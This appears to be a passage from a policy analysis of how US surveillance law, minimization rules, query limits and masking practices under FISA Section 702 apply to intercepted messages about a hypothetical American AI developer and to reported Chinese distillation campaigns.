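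Such messages would disclose little about Company A's unreleased work, since distillers mostly see what customers see. Some might not even count as "concerning" Company A in the NSA's sense. For example, a message praising a released model's answers arguably reveals only public information, because anyone with an account can use the model. A message describing a working method for defeating the company's account checks would reveal something that isn't public.

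Section 702 less clearly allows the agencies to target the manager than the state hackers, because a private developer is harder to fit under the public certification topics. His messages to colleagues in China would probably travel over Chinese services anyway, which the government cannot compel to help under Section 702, so the NSA would more likely rely on Executive Order 12333.

### Official statements about distillation

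In early 2025, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, claimed "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Newsday, but he did not say what the evidence was. American officials have made increasingly specific accusations since then.

The first formal accusation came on 23 April 2026, in a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent it to the heads of federal agencies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kratsios wrote that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, which he did not name. "Information" could mean intercepts, reports from the companies or both, and the passages the press has quoted do not show which.

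The companies had certainly supplied some of the information. Defense One (2026) reported that OpenAI wrote to members of the House committee on China in February about "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distill its models and those of other American labs. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic told a House committee what they had detected. Anthropic also shares technical data on distillation campaigns with what it calls relevant authorities. Kratsios may simply have been relying on counts like Anthropic's when he referred to "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

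In the memorandum, Kratsios also promised to tell American AI companies about "the tactics employed and actors involved". The government may have known things the companies did not, or it may have been passing one lab's findings on to another. Just Security points out that the labs have shared little with each other about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows, so OpenAI could learn from the government something that Anthropic had discovered.

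In June President Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, which directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect advanced models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The memorandum does not add to the evidence of theft, but it could affect collection, because an analyst who wants to target foreigners trying to copy American models can now cite it.

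The most detailed statement is a joint advisory that the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 8 September 2026. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises it. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They listed the models each company had used and, in some cases, which models it had trained on the output. They said, for example, that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations "groundless and legally unsound".

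Because the NSA also works with private companies to defend American networks, its name on the advisory does not show that the warning was based on signals intelligence. CISA is a civilian cyber-defence agency and does not collect foreign intelligence. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) correctly identifies who issued the warning, but it is not evidence that the agencies had intercepted anything.

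Several details suggest that the companies were a source. The agencies wrote that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which Anthropic had already reported in February. They also cited industry disclosures about networks of fraudulent accounts. They used DeepSeek's own technical report to challenge its claim that it had trained one of its models for only $5.6 million.

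Other claims go beyond what Anthropic had published. The agencies described StepFun spreading its requests across a pool of employees' accounts, and Chinese firms automatically removing identifying data from their requests. OpenAI, Google and xAI could have seen some of this in their own traffic. It is less clear how an American provider could know what a Chinese developer did with the answers, although Anthropic did compare the timing of MiniMax's requests with its public product plans. The agencies could have learned this from intercepts, former employees or published research, but no official has said which they used.

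The same problem affects the advisory's broadest claim, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI development strategy. A count of exchanges shows that a developer collected a lot of data, but not how much worse its model would have been without that data. EconoTimes notes that neither the advisory nor Anthropic's figures measure how much China's AI sector as a whole relies on distillation. The agencies may have better evidence than they have published, but outsiders cannot count it in support of the claim.

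They were more cautious about the Chinese government, writing that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld notes that they presented this as an inference and offered no direct evidence that the state had directed the campaigns. An intercepted conversation between a company and a ministry would be the obvious way to find out, but the agencies have not said that they have one.

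The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced in April 2026, would give the executive branch 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted capabilities from American models. The executive branch would also have to document any material help from those entities' governments, publish a list of those responsible, and report to Congress. Just Security argues that this would let Congress and the public examine part of the government's internal record, which for sanctions often includes classified intelligence. The public list could still omit whether the government had relied on an intercept or on a lab's own logs.

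## Minimization: what may be kept and searched

Once the NSA has collected a message about Company A, its minimization procedures limit how long it can keep the message and what its analysts can do with it. FISA requires such procedures to restrict the collection, retention and sharing of non-public information about US persons, as far as the need for foreign intelligence allows. This section describes the NSA's July 2024 procedures. ODNI released a later set in September 2025, which the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) describes as "very similar". The government usually releases the procedures together with the court opinion that approved them, so the current procedures are probably secret, like the March 2026 opinion.

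### How the NSA reviews and deletes messages

The NSA requires an analyst who opens a message to check whether any participant was outside the United States, whether the message is to or from a target, and whether it appears to contain foreign intelligence information or evidence of a crime. All three Company A messages involve a target abroad, so what happens to them depends on their content.

Suppose the recruiter also writes to an old classmate, an American who now works at Company A, and the message is only about a school reunion. The NSA has to destroy the message at "the earliest practicable point" at which staff can tell that its information about a US person is "clearly not relevant to the authorized purpose of the acquisition". Because the information must be "clearly" irrelevant, an analyst who is unsure whether a remark about Company A's hiring plans matters can leave it in the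 database.

Destruction also depends on somebody reading the message. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the FISC inferred in April 2024 from the large number of accounts under collection that the agencies were probably acquiring a lot of US person information. Analysts are unlikely to read all of it. The general time limit for a message that nobody opens is five years after the expiry of the certification that authorised its collection. Because a certification can run for a year, the agencies can keep such a message for almost six years. If the certification expired in March 2026, the NSA could keep a message collected in April 2025 until March 2031, when Company A's unreleased model would be long obsolete.

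The most important exception to the five-year limit lets the NSA keep a message that it has reviewed and found useful, if its rules would allow a report that refers to the US person. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court notes that the agencies' procedures "permit indefinite retention of foreign intelligence information".

The NSA can also keep an encrypted message for as long as it needs to break the encryption, and for five years after it succeeds. Hackers who stole Company A's files would probably encrypt them before sending them, so the NSA could hold an unreadable copy for decades. It can keep technical information, such as keys and credentials, for as long as it uses that information in codebreaking. This exception probably would not apply to Message 3, a list of credentials, because the NSA would rarely need a stolen Company A password to decode anything.

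The head of the NSA's Operations Directorate can extend the limit for a category of messages if intelligence or counterintelligence work requires it. The head must put the decision in writing, and the Justice Department has to notify the FISC. Messages about attempts to steal AI models could form such a category, but there is no public sign that the NSA has created one. The Justice Department can also tell the NSA to preserve particular messages for a lawsuit, and normally only staff working on that lawsuit can then see them.

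Some upstream collection arrives in bundles of several messages. If one message in a bundle meets the standard for keeping, the NSA can keep the whole bundle, including any email from Company A.

Legal correspondence has extra protection. Suppose Company A consults a foreign lawyer whom the NSA is targeting for other reasons. An analyst who recognises their emails as legal correspondence must destroy any that contain neither foreign intelligence nor evidence of a crime, and refer the rest to the NSA's own lawyers.

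The NSA can give raw messages to a foreign government that helps with translation or technical analysis. The foreign staff cannot use the messages for anything else and must return or destroy them afterwards. If the officials in message 1 spoke a language that few American analysts know, an allied agency might read their views on Company A's model before anyone in Washington did.

These limits protect only US persons. If a message concerns Company A's British subsidiary and no US person, the NSA can keep it for as long as other laws and policies allow.

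### The "necessary to" test

FISA defines foreign intelligence information in 50 U.S.C. 1801(e). It includes information that relates to the ability of the United States to protect itself against:

- an attack or other "grave hostile acts" by a foreign power or its agent
- sabotage, international terrorism or the spread of weapons of mass destruction by a foreign power or its agent
- clandestine intelligence activities by a foreign intelligence service or a foreign power's agent
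- international trafficking in certain drugs, which Congress added in 2024

The definition also includes information about a foreign power or foreign territory that relates to national defence, national security or the conduct of foreign affairs. Throughout the definition, the standard is "necessary to" instead of "relates to" when the information concerns a US person. The definition does not mention technology or economic competition, so an analyst who wants to keep information about an AI company has to connect that information to one of the purposes it lists.

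The two standards apply at different stages. In its 2025 opinions, the FISC used "relates to" when it considered whom the NSA could target, because targets are always foreigners. It used "necessary to" when it considered searches for US persons and reports about them. The NSA can target a foreign official because his messages are likely to *relate* to his government's plans, but information about Company A in those messages counts as foreign intelligence only if it is *necessary*.

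The FISC enforced this distinction on 20 February 2025, when it rejected the NSA's and CIA's procedures for the new drug-trafficking certification. Government lawyers had argued that the procedures included the stricter standard because they referred to the statutory definition, and that staff knew how to apply it. The court replied that the procedures did not "expressly acknowledge" the standard for searches about US persons or explain how staff should decide whether information met it. The certification would have let the NSA target people with no link to a foreign power, including minor figures in the drug trade. The court thought it "virtually guaranteed" that many of the targets' messages would contain no foreign intelligence.

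The court suggested writing the standard into the procedures and adding practical guidance. ODNI (2025) describes the court's objection as resting on "narrow grounds".

On 18 March, before it approved the amended drug-trafficking procedures, the court renewed the certifications on foreign governments, terrorism and weapons of mass destruction without requiring the same change. It reasoned that collection on those subjects was far less likely to produce US person information that did not meet the stricter standard. The "necessary to" standard still applies by law to messages like those about Company A, but the court has not required the NSA to explain it to the analysts who handle them.

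This reasoning is less convincing for technology companies. An official who follows American AI developers has a clear link to a foreign government, but his messages may be full of commercial detail about Company A that nobody needs for national defence. Analysts reading them would benefit from guidance as much as analysts who read drug traffickers' messages.

The three Company A messages show how much the standard leaves to judgment.

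The answer for message 1 depends on what the officials say. If they mention a source inside Company A, they are describing clandestine intelligence activity, and the government could hardly stop it without knowing which company has the leak. If they only discuss how well the model did in Company A's internal tests, the case is weaker. Their opinion of the model is information about a foreign power, but the test results are about Company A. It is hard to argue that national security depends on getting those results from an intercept when the government could ask the company. An analyst could still justify keeping the conversation for what it reveals about the foreign government's thinking. The test results would then probably stay in the database too, because the procedures mostly deal with whole communications.

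Whether the engineer's identity is necessary in Message 2 depends on the recruiter's employer. If the institute gathers technology for an intelligence service, the offer may be part of a clandestine operation, and the engineer's identity is necessary to stop it. If it is an ordinary research institute making an open job offer, the email relates to the foreign government's plans for AI, but the engineer's name is probably not necessary. Because the engineer is in California, the NSA would presume the engineer was a US person unless it had reason to think otherwise, such as knowing about the work visa.

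Message 3 easily meets the standard. A state hacking team's list of stolen logins is information about clandestine intelligence activity, and the government cannot protect the victims without knowing who they are. This applies to all forty-one companies, even those that would not otherwise interest intelligence analysts.

### The FBI and Executive Order 12333

The FBI has its own court-approved procedures for the small share of Section 702 material it receives. Like the NSA's, they set deadlines for destroying raw data but allow the agency to keep foreign intelligence information indefinitely. The main practical difference is that the FBI is also a law enforcement agency. If the engineer in message 2 replied offering to bring Company A's source code, the NSA could pass the reply to investigators as evidence of a crime, while the FBI could open a case itself.

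Neither set of procedures covers messages that the NSA intercepts overseas under Executive Order 12333. For those, the agency follows the rules for Defense Department intelligence agencies in DoD Manual 5240.01 and a separate annex on signals intelligence. A federal statute, 50 U.S.C. 1813, generally limits keeping such communications to five years, except when every party is reasonably believed to be a non-US person. Message 1 would fall within that exception, even though it is about Company A. If the NSA intercepted it from a satellite link abroad, the statute would not limit how long the agency could keep it.

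### Searching for a company by name

A query is a search of messages that an agency already holds. ODNI lists company names, email addresses and phone numbers as examples of search terms. An analyst could presumably also search for Company A's email domain, which would find messages between the company's staff and any of the agency's targets.

A query can bring together information from several unrelated targets, although it collects nothing new. One search for Company A might return the officials' conversation, the recruiter's emails and the hackers' list. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepts that a search for a US person usually causes "a further, post-acquisition intrusion" into that person's privacy, because the person was never a target.

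For every query, apart from limited exceptions such as testing and court orders, the analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence information, have a specific factual basis for expecting to find it, and design the search to avoid returning other material unnecessarily. When the search term identifies a US person, the information the analyst expects to find must also meet the "necessary to" standard.

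An analyst who had read message 3 could easily meet this standard when searching for Company A's domain to see whether the hackers had used the stolen logins. If a White House adviser instead asked how Company A's next model was progressing, the analyst would find the standard much harder to meet. The analyst would need specific facts suggesting that the database held foreign intelligence on the subject, and would have to explain why the government needed it. But if the model were already a known target of foreign espionage, the analyst could find a proper reason for much the same search.

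At the NSA, a lawyer must approve a term that identifies a US person before an analyst uses it to search the contents of messages. CIA and NCTC analysts must write down the facts that justify the search. FBI staff need a written justification and the approval of a supervisor or lawyer, unless the search could help prevent death or serious injury. All four agencies must keep a record of the US person terms they use.

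Congress tightened the FBI's rules in April 2024 through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. FBI staff must now opt in to searching Section 702 data, which the system could previously include by default. The Justice Department must audit every FBI query for a US person within 180 days. The law also bars the FBI from searching the data solely to find evidence of a crime, except in emergencies or to meet its obligations in litigation. According to ODNI, the FBI's procedures apply this ban to data collected under any certification.

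The exception for litigation could matter to technology companies, because prosecutors in a trade-secret case like Linwei Ding's might have to search for material they must disclose to the defence. The FBI made 1,081 searches of this kind in 2025, up from 113 the year before, though ODNI says the number depends heavily on which cases are under way.

Searching for the name of Company A's model, rather than the company, might avoid some of these rules. The NSA's minimization procedures do not treat a product's brand name as identifying a US person. If the agency applies the same definition to queries, an analyst could search for everything foreign targets had written about the model without the approval needed to search for its developer. The analyst would still have to expect the search to find foreign intelligence.

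### How many searches the agencies make

ODNI publishes the number of searches for US persons, a category that in these figures includes companies.

| Searches for US persons in Section 702 data | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI search terms | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |
| NSA, CIA and NCTC search terms | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata only | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |

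The FBI's reporting year runs from December to November, so its 2025 figure covers December 2024 through November 2025. Metadata means details about a message, such as addresses and times, but not its text.

The FBI's query total fell by about 90 percent between 2023 and 2024. ODNI attributes the lower numbers largely to tighter technical and policy controls and to staff caution about the new law. The total then rose by about a third in 2025. But the share of queries returning any Section 702 data fell from 38 percent in 2024 to 28 percent in 2025, according to an FBI letter to Congress described in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans' data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025*. If those percentages apply to the published totals, about 2,100 queries returned data in each year, and almost all of the increase was in queries that returned none.

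The totals count search terms, not people or companies. The FBI counts each term once, however often its staff use it, but a single company might appear under its name, its domain and several email addresses. The FBI also runs "batch jobs", which search for many terms at once. If one term in a batch refers to a US person, the FBI counts every term in that batch. A batch search for the forty-one companies in message 3 and 200 foreign internet addresses would therefore add 241 to the published total.

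The President's Intelligence Advisory Board estimated that more than 60 percent of the NSA's search terms refer to companies or other entities. That is still the best public guide to how many terms refer to companies, though it doesn't cover other agencies. No published figure shows how often any agency has searched for an AI developer.

### Looking for victims of hacking

ODNI says that agencies use queries to identify possible victims of foreign cyberattacks. After reading message 3, for example, an analyst could search the messages of the hackers and their associates for each company's domain. The results might show that the hackers had used a login at one company, copied files from another and not yet tried the rest. The government could then warn the companies in order of urgency.

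A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the hackers may have left Company A alone or may have discussed it on a service the agency does not collect from. Interpreting an empty result would be especially hard for the FBI, because it receives data on so few of the targets.

In 2025 the FBI began recording why its staff searched for US persons. It estimates that they used 786 terms primarily to protect the person they were searching for, and 3,934 terms for people or organisations that were targets or subjects of its investigations. Protective searches made up about a tenth of the total. The true share may be higher, because the estimate leaves out searches where staff said at the time that they were unsure whether the purpose was protective.

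### Whether a search should need a warrant

Supporters of a warrant requirement object that an agency needs a Title I order to read Company A's emails directly, but only internal approval to search for emails the company has exchanged with foreign targets. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) argues in *Decoding 702* that this "backdoor access" is not really incidental, because the FBI routinely and deliberately searches for Americans' messages.

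The Brennan Center adds that internal supervision has failed. It says the FBI has searched with tools that do not record the searches properly, so abuses are "likely going undetected and unreported". It wants agents to get a warrant or a Title I order before they read Americans' messages. The FBI's record partly supports this argument. According to Nextgov/FCW, the bureau has admitted to improper searches for information about people involved in the January 6, 2021, attack on the Capitol and people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020. Those searches predate the 2024 reforms, and the known examples concern individuals, not companies.

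The government's main answer is that it has already collected the messages lawfully. ODNI calls a query "a basic analytic step" and argues that it can protect privacy, for example by showing that an innocent person shares a suspect's name. An analyst can find a message about Company A without a query, by reading the investor's correspondence. A warrant requirement for queries would not prevent that, and it might encourage analysts to read more of a target's messages.

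The courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant to search Section 702 data. The FISC assesses the programme as a whole and asks whether its safeguards are reasonable, so it does not require a separate Fourth Amendment justification for each search. But in January 2025 a federal district court in Brooklyn held in *United States v. Hasbajrami* that the government violated the Fourth Amendment by searching such data without a warrant. The ACLU's *Section 702 Memorandum and Order* (2025) describes the ruling as the first of its kind.

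Under that ruling, the government must show probable cause to a court for each search that uses a US person term, unless an established exception applies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*. The case is on appeal to the Second Circuit for the second time. A district court's ruling does not bind the FISC, which approved the query rules again two months later.

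The constitutional argument is strongest when a company took part in the communication. The finance chief's emails to the foreign investor are Company A's own correspondence, so the company has a privacy interest in them. It has a much weaker claim to privacy in a conversation between two foreign officials, however much they know about its model. A law requiring a warrant for any search using a US person's name would protect Company A in both cases, and so would go further than the usual constitutional argument.

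In April 2024, an amendment requiring a warrant for searches about US persons failed in the House on a tied vote of 212 to 212. In the current Congress, H.R. 8035 would extend Section 702 without changes, while S. 3893 would require a warrant for these searches, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The Brennan Center proposes that agents need a warrant only to read the results of a search, which might keep the number of warrants manageable. Under that rule, the FBI would have had to apply for at most about 2,100 warrants in 2025, and fewer if some of the results were only metadata. That would still be a large increase for a court that issued 278 probable-cause orders that year. Agents would presumably drop many of the searches rather than apply for warrants, which supporters would regard as a benefit and the FBI as a loss.

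Searches to protect a victim are the hardest case for a warrant requirement. The government could not get a Title I order for Company A, because being hacked by a foreign power does not make a company its agent. An ordinary criminal warrant would be more plausible, since hacking is a crime and the messages might contain evidence of it. But agents would need probable cause to expect evidence about Company A in particular, and they would often be searching to find out whether there was any.

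The company's consent could solve part of this problem. Under the NSA's procedures, an official with authority to act for an organisation can consent on its behalf. Company A would probably agree to a search for hackers who had its passwords. But to ask for consent, the government would have to tell the company that it might be a victim, which could reveal a secret source. The government would also have to contact all forty-one companies in message 3, some of which might take weeks to answer.

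The 2024 amendment made exceptions for consent, for imminent threats to life or of bodily harm, and for known cybersecurity threat signatures, such as code that identifies malicious software. The signature exception would let an analyst search for the hackers' software but probably not for Company A's domain. Stolen logins at an AI company would rarely threaten anyone's life, so the analyst would most likely have to ask for consent.

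A broader exemption for victims would remove the delay, but it would be easy to misuse. A search for Company A's domain returns the same messages, including the finance chief's letters to the investor, whatever the analyst's motive. An AI developer is a plausible victim of foreign espionage at almost any time, so an analyst curious about its business could nearly always say the search was meant to protect it.

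Congress could reduce this risk by limiting the exemption to the messages of suspected hackers and their associates. An analyst could then search those messages for Company A without a warrant, but would need one to search the investor's. Congress could also require agencies to tell the company about the search after a fixed period, unless a judge agreed to a delay. Based on the FBI's figures, about nine-tenths of its searches would still need a warrant, so an exemption for victims would not defeat the purpose of the reform.

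### The FISC's opinion of March 2026

The FISC's opinion of 17 March 2026 was still unpublished when EPIC sued for it, months after senators had tried to get it released. In April, Wyden agreed to support a short extension of Section 702 after Senate Intelligence Committee leaders promised to press for publication within 15 days, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal* (2026). The administration refused to meet that deadline. Wyden wrote in June that the opinion describes "serious abuses" that affect Americans' rights. Laperruque argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) that the continued secrecy is illegal.

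Public knowledge of the opinion's contents comes mostly from talking points that the administration sent to members of Congress and that The New York Times obtained. The newspaper, as quoted by The American Prospect (2026), reported that the court told agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" to comply with the rules on searches for Americans' information. A year earlier, the court had been more positive about the FBI, noting that the bureau's reforms seemed to be improving its compliance with the query rules, according to ODNI (2025).

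The reports do not explain how the filter tools work. Presumably they let an analyst narrow a set of messages already on the screen. An analyst reading the foreign investor's correspondence could filter it to his emails with Company A's finance chief, which would have much the same effect as a query for the finance chief's name. If the system did not record this as a query, no lawyer or supervisor would have approved it, the Justice Department might not audit it, and the published totals would not include it.

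## Masking: when a report withholds a company's name

If an analyst decides that a message about Company A contains foreign intelligence, the NSA can report it to readers elsewhere in the government, such as diplomats, White House staff and FBI agents. Few of these readers are allowed to see the raw message, so the NSA must decide whether to name the company in its report.

### What a mask replaces

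Masking replaces a US person's identity with a generic phrase. ODNI's examples include "a named U.S. company" and "a U.S. person email address". Here, "named" means that the NSA has the name, but the report withholds it. Analysts can number the phrases when a report mentions several people or companies. *When is it permissible to identify an American in an intelligence report?*, an explainer on the intelligence agencies' public website, uses "named U.S. person #1".

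A masked report on message 1 might state that two officials at a foreign science ministry expect a named U.S. company's unreleased model to outperform their country's best model. The NSA can name the officials because they are not U.S. persons.

Masking a company can require removing more than its name. In its July 2024 procedures, the NSA defines identification as a US person's name, address or unique title, or other personal identifiers that appear in connection with that person's activities. The engineer's work email address in message 2 probably ends in Company A's domain, so the NSA would have to mask the address too.

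Often the report does not need to mention the company at all. In the explainer's example, a report on how a foreign hacker's techniques have changed over six months can leave out the victims.

*Review of U.S. Person Privacy Protections* (Richards, 2017) describes how the NSA makes these decisions. Richards ran the agency's privacy office, which reviewed the FISA-based reports from June 2017 that contained US person information. Every report must meet a stated intelligence need, and a senior analyst reviews any draft that includes US person information. The NSA can restrict a sensitive report to particular organisations, job titles or individuals.

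According to Richards, the NSA often masks an identity because only some of a report's readers need it. One example in the explainer is a report that foreign hackers have broken into the accounts of "a named U.S. general". The Defense Department needs the general's name to secure the accounts, but other departments only need to know that the foreign government is targeting senior officers. Similarly, the FBI might need to know that the recruiter in message 2 wrote to Company A's engineer, while an official who follows foreign AI policy might only need to know that the institute is recruiting Americans.

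Richards notes that the NSA applies consistent rules on US person information whichever legal authority it used to collect a message. It should therefore treat Company A's name the same way if it took message 1 from a satellite link under Executive Order 12333. The Section 702 procedures apply the same restrictions to finished intelligence that the NSA shares with foreign governments.

### The legal grounds for naming a company

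FISA (50 U.S.C. 1801(h)(2)) bars agencies from sharing non-public information in a way that identifies a US person without that person's consent, unless the identity is "necessary to understand foreign intelligence information or assess its importance".

A reader can understand a report without being able to assess its importance. Suppose a report states that a foreign air force is about to buy an AI model from a named U.S. company. The deal matters much more if the seller is a leading developer than if it is a start-up with three employees.

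The rule has a large exception for the first part of FISA's definition of foreign intelligence information, section 1801(e)(1), which lists specific threats such as attacks and clandestine intelligence activities. The rule does apply to the second part, section 1801(e)(2), which covers other information about foreign powers.

If a foreign intelligence service is spying on Company A, the government must therefore show that it needs the information about the company to protect against the spying, but it does not have to show separately that readers need the name. If a foreign ministry is only discussing Company A's place in the AI market, the name itself must be necessary. The distinction is sensible because the government can rarely stop an attack without knowing the victim, but it can usually understand a foreign government's thinking without knowing which American company is being discussed.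 A US official is also more likely to want a name out of political or commercial curiosity in the second case.

The exception does not allow the NSA to send the name to everyone. Under the NSA's procedures, a reader must need the identity for official duties, and at least one of ten listed grounds must apply. Those most relevant to an AI company are:

- The company has consented, or the information about it is public.
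- Readers need the company's identity to understand the intelligence or assess its importance.
- The company may be the target of a foreign power's intelligence activities.
- Readers need the company's identity to understand or assess a communications or network security vulnerability.
- A foreign power owns or controls the company, directly or indirectly.
- The information appears to contain evidence of a crime, and the NSA is sending it to law enforcement.

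The rule that allows a report to name a company because of foreign ownership could matter to AI developers that raise money from state investment funds. The foreign government fund that holds 8 percent of Company A presumably does not control it. If the fund bought a majority, the NSA could name Company A under that rule, even though an American corporation can remain a US person under foreign ownership.

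A more unusual ground covers NSA searches that vet foreigners who want to travel to the United States. Suppose Company A hires a researcher from abroad, and the search turns up messages in which the researcher discusses the company with a foreign institute. In 2025 the government narrowed this ground. According to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, foreign intelligence about a US person from such a search must now be significant and necessary to protect against terrorism or drug trafficking. Spying on an AI company is neither terrorism nor drug trafficking, so the NSA could probably share the information about Company A only if the messages pointed to an imminent threat of serious harm to life or property. The NSA told the court that it had never shared US person information under this provision.

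All of these grounds permit the NSA to name a company but do not require it to. ODNI states that, as a matter of policy, the NSA may still mask an identity when one of them applies, and there is good evidence that it does. ODNI attributes jumps in unmasked identities in 2023 and 2025 to a single report each year about foreign hackers' attempts to break into critical infrastructure. The NSA must have originally masked many identities in those reports, even though at least one of the grounds for naming hacking victims very probably applied.

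The FISC must approve any change to the listed grounds for naming a company. But there is no public sign that it must approve a change in how often the NSA, as a matter of policy, masks names it could lawfully include. The agency could therefore probably name more companies without changing its procedures.

### How the rules apply to the Company A messages

If the officials in message 1 only compare Company A's model with their own country's models, their conversation is at most information about a foreign power under section 1801(e)(2). The NSA could name Company A only if its identity were necessary to understand the intelligence or assess its importance. Most readers would not need the name, since the main point is that a foreign government thinks its country is behind. An official deciding whether to restrict exports of the model would have a better case for needing the name, and could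 ask the NSA for it.

If the officials mention a source inside Company A, however, the NSA could name the company to the FBI. That part of the conversation concerns clandestine intelligence activity, so the statutory rule on identities does not apply to it, and the company may be the target of a foreign power's intelligence activities.

The same conversation could therefore contain one passage in which the NSA may name the company and another in which it should mask the name. Masking the name in one half of a report would be pointless if the other half revealed it. The simplest solution would be to write two reports, one that masks the name and covers the foreign government's view of American AI, and one that names the company and goes only to a few counterintelligence officers.

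Once Company A releases the model and publishes its test results, the NSA can name the company in a report that repeats those results, because they are public. If the report includes anything the officials knew that Company A had not published, the NSA needs another ground for naming the company.

If the recruiter in message 2 works for an intelligence service, the NSA can name Company A and, if the engineer is a US person, the engineer. The FBI would probably need both names, while a report for a wider audience could refer to "an employee of a named U.S. company". If the institute is openly offering an ordinary research job, the NSA should leave out or mask the engineer's name.

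If the engineer is a foreigner on a work visa, the rule still protects Company A's name but not the engineer's. Many AI researchers list their employer online or on their papers, so if a report named the engineer and masked the company, readers could often identify the company anyway. To protect the company, the NSA would have to withhold the engineer's name as well.

The NSA's case for naming companies is strongest in Message 3, because the forty-one companies on the state hackers' list are targets of a foreign power. The law would probably let the NSA name all of them in its first report to readers who help secure the companies' networks.

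It is less clear whether the NSA would do so. An informal NSA guide from about 1998 told staff to include US names when they obtained "specific, actionable threat information" about US persons. Staff could also telephone readers who needed the warning. Afterwards they had to explain the decision in a memorandum and account for the report to the inspector general. Message 3 is specific and actionable, so under that guide the report should name the companies. However, the guide is old, and the more recent reports on critical infrastructure suggest that the NSA sometimes masks victims' names first and releases them later.

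### Naming the model but not the company

Suppose Company A calls its model Larch. Under the NSA's procedures, "a reference to a product by brand name, or manufacturer's name" is not an identification of a US person. Taken literally, this rule would let an analyst write "Larch" in a report while masking Company A's name.

The exception is useful for ordinary descriptions. If a foreign minister arrives on a Boeing 747, the NSA should not have to write that he arrived on "a named U.S. company's aircraft." Masking the model's name would be equally awkward if the minister's staff used Larch to translate documents. The report would be about the staff, and Company A would be no more involved than Boeing was in the flight.

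The procedures also mention a manufacturer's name, but the punctuation leaves it unclear whether the name has to describe a product. NCTC's *Section 702 Minimization Procedures* (2024) punctuate the same exception more clearly, referring to a product "by brand name or manufacturer's name". On that reading, an analyst could write that the staff used "a Company A chatbot", but could not use the exception to report what Company A's executives had told an investor.

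The harder case is a report that uses the product's name to convey information about the company. An analyst might write that "a named U.S. company" expects to finish training the next version of Larch in March. The brand name exception means that naming Larch does not count as identifying Company A. But the procedures also require a masked report to use a generic term so that the information "cannot reasonably be connected with an identifiable United States person", and anyone who has heard of Larch could easily connect it to Company A.

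The procedures contain no explicit rule for resolving this conflict. The best reading is that the exception covers references to a product as a product, but does not let an analyst disclose a company's activities under its brand name. The definition of identification supports this reading because it treats other personal identifiers as identifying when they appear in the context of a US person's activities. Company A's activities include its training schedule but not a foreign official's use of the finished model.

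On this reading, the NSA could name Larch in a report that a foreign developer had trained its own model on Larch's answers. If the report also described how Company A had tried to stop the copying, the NSA should mask the name, unless Company A had already made those efforts public or another ground for naming applied.

An unreleased model raises a further problem because it may have only an internal code name. If the officials in message 1 call the model "Project Nine", that is hardly a brand name, since no product is sold under it. A code name that has never appeared in public might conceal the company as well as a generic phrase would. But if a journalist later published the name, readers could easily identify the company in old reports that used it.

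### When only a few companies fit the description

A reader may be able to identify a masked company from the rest of the report. Richards calls this contextual identification and writes that, under the NSA's guidance, analysts should avoid it. The older NSA guide contained the same instruction and a rule that private entities "must be rendered generically".

It is much easier to hide the identity of a bank or a restaurant chain than that of a developer of the most advanced AI models. Suppose five American companies could have built the model that the officials discuss in message 1. A report that mentions "a named U.S. AI developer" gives a reader a one-in-five chance of guessing correctly. If it adds that the company plans a release in the spring, perhaps only two companies fit. If it then mentions that a foreign government's fund owns part of the company, only Company A may be left. None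 of these details would identify the company alone, but a reader could combine them, even if they appeared in separate reports.

The likely readers make the problem worse. According to Richards, contextual identification depends on whether an authorised recipient can work out who the US person is. A military commander might not know which company a report refers to, but a White House adviser on AI, who may speak to all five companies regularly, could probably tell. An analyst would have to mask the company with the best-informed reader in mind.

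The analyst could make the company harder to identify by writing "a named U.S. technology company", or simply "a named U.S. company", and leaving out the release date and the investor. But if the report also left out that the product was an advanced AI model, it would lose most of its value, because a policymaker would learn almost nothing from a foreign ministry's interest in an unspecified American product.

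The NSA could instead write mainly about the foreign side, as the older guide advised. For example, it could report that the officials expected American models to stay ahead of theirs for another year, which would not point to any one company. This would work well if the officials were discussing competition in general, but not if their conclusion depended on a result that only Company A had achieved.

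Message 2 has a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the recruiter wants someone who has worked on a rare training technique, a report that describes the technique could identify the engineer, because only a few people may have published papers on it. Message 3 is much easier to mask. A report that hackers have stolen logins from forty-one American companies does not reveal that Company A is among them, unless it mentions that one is an AI developer.

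Partial masking can also mislead. If a report states that a foreign government has a source inside a U.S. AI developer, readers may guess which company it is. Someone who guesses wrong could distrust a company that has no leak and keep sharing sensitive information with the company that does. Where readers are bound to guess, the NSA would do better to give the name to the few who need it and send everyone else a report without the revealing details.

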